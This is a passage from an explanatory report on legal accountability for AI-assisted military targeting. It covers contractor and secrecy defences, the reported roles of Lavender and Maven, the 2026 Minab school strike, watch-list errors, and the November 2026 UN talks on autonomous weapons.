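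Contractors have a further defence, which the US Supreme Court set out in 1988 after a Marine drowned in a helicopter with an escape hatch that opened outwards. A supplier is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment matched them, and the supplier warned the government of dangers that only the supplier knew about. A company that built a targeting program to the Pentagon's detailed design could use this defence. The defence fits a general-purpose AI model less well because the company designed the model itself. It also fails if the company knew that old phone data caused mistakes and did not warn the government.

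Secrecy can end a case before a court reaches these questions. In 1953 the Supreme Court let the government withhold the accident report on a bomber crash from the widows of three men who died in it. When the report became public decades later, it described poor maintenance and contained little about the secret equipment on board. A judge can test a claim of secrecy by reading the document in private, but the government opposed this in the 1953 case.

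The military force that made the mistake often investigates it too. In August 2021, a US drone strike on a car in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The Pentagon first defended the strike, then admitted its mistake after journalists investigated. The Air Force's inspector general blamed confirmation bias and poor communication but found no violation of the law, and nobody was punished. AI was not the reported cause, but an inquiry into a strike on the van would probably also find no violation and lead to no punishment.

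### Known uses of AI in targeting

In February 2024 an official at US Central Command, which runs US military operations in the Middle East, told Bloomberg that AI had helped identify targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria that month, and that people checked its recommendations. Israel's army has confirmed that it uses a system called the Gospel to recommend targets.

Claims about another Israeli system, Lavender, are more serious and less certain. In April 2024 *+972 Magazine* reported, citing six unnamed intelligence officers, that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The officers said about 10% of its identifications were wrong and staff sometimes spent only 20 seconds on a target. The army denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence. No independent inquiry with access to the records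 appears to have settled the dispute.

The deadliest reported case involving the United States is the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran. Калинин (2026), in *Провал разведки и технологий*, reports that the strike killed at least 123 children. In September, The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reported that the US military had not officially acknowledged responsibility, but that Central Command had tightened its targeting procedures and was using AI more to verify intelligence.

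The role of AI in the strike is not established. Bloomberg based its account on officials involved in an internal Pentagon review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarizes that account and lists outdated satellite images, flawed intelligence, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI as contributing causes. AI was one cause among several in this account, so the headline exaggerates its part. Bloomberg also reported that Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting system, had recommended the site, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026). Retired general David Petraeus's belief that a human made the final call is his own opinion, not a finding of the review.

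EconoTimes also reports that a UN mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. No court has tested that allegation, and neither the United States nor Iran has joined the ICC. In July, members of Congress demanded the findings of the Pentagon's investigation, as Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. The Pentagon had still not published them in late October.

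If Bloomberg's account is right, the case for state responsibility hardly depends on AI. A force that attacks a building using old images may have failed to take feasible precautions, whether a program or an analyst suggested the target. The staffing cuts could matter more to the responsibility of individual commanders, particularly if someone warned them that too few people remained to check targets. Using a second AI system to verify intelligence will help only if it has newer information than the first.

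### Surveillance and watch lists

People whom a state wrongly watches or puts on a list may never find out. In 2013 the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the lawyers and journalists who brought it could not show that the government had intercepted their messages. Rahinah Ibrahim, a doctoral student at Stanford, learned that she was on a list when police arrested her at San Francisco airport in 2005. An FBI agent had put her on it by mistake when filling in a form. A judge did not order the government to correct its records until 2014, partly because officials claimed that the evidence was secret.

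An agent that adds names to a list could repeat such an error thousands of times. Britain has a better procedure for finding out. Its Investigatory Powers Tribunal can examine secret evidence itself and accepts complaints from people who cannot prove that anyone spied on them, but it often cannot tell them what it found.

### The UN decision of November 2026

On 21 November 2026, states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm, agreed at a UN conference in Geneva to start developing rules on autonomous weapons. They will "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

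The decision leaves open whether the rules will be legally binding and what they will prohibit. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text weakened during the last night. At about 2 a.m. it still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both, and by 3:30 they were gone. Løvold writes for an organisation that campaigns for a treaty, but the agreed wording supports his account.

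The new mandate, to produce an instrument, is still a small step forward. The previous one was only to "consider and formulate" elements of an instrument, according to the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2025).

According to Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, the United States argues that the existing laws of war already govern autonomous weapons and prefers something closer to guidelines than a treaty, a view that Russia, India and Turkey support. At a preparatory meeting in September, US diplomats asked for several more years to work out how those laws apply. Russia went further, seeing no convincing case for new restrictions and wanting each state to choose its own form of human control, according to the automatic transcript of that meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

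The United States is right that attacking civilians is already illegal, whatever the weapon, but existing law does not specify how long an operator must spend on a target or which records a force must keep. The case of the van would depend on those points. An expert group, the GGE on LAWS, had discussed some of them before the conference. Its December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (2025), stated that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines" and called for internal investigations of possible violations. *Statement on Box V* (2026), by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, welcomed the first point but argued that real accountability also requires meaningful human control.

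The group adopted a weaker text in September. Citing The Washington Post, IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) reported that the two countries had forced the removal of a requirement that humans review targets selected by AI. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026) reported that they also removed requirements for the weapons to work predictably and reliably. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) still judged the text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. France told the September meeting that states had yet to work out how to put accountability into practice.

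Even the stronger draft would have left each armed force to investigate itself. A more useful instrument would require armed forces to record what the operator saw and for how long, preserve those records after any civilian death, and give them to investigators outside the chain of command. These requirements would not reveal a weapon's design to an enemy.

Løvold concludes that states that want binding rules will have to pursue them elsewhere. Campaigners did this with landmines in the 1990s, and more than 120 states signed a ban in 1997. But the United States and Russia never joined it. A treaty on autonomous weapons without them would not bind two of the countries most likely to use such weapons.
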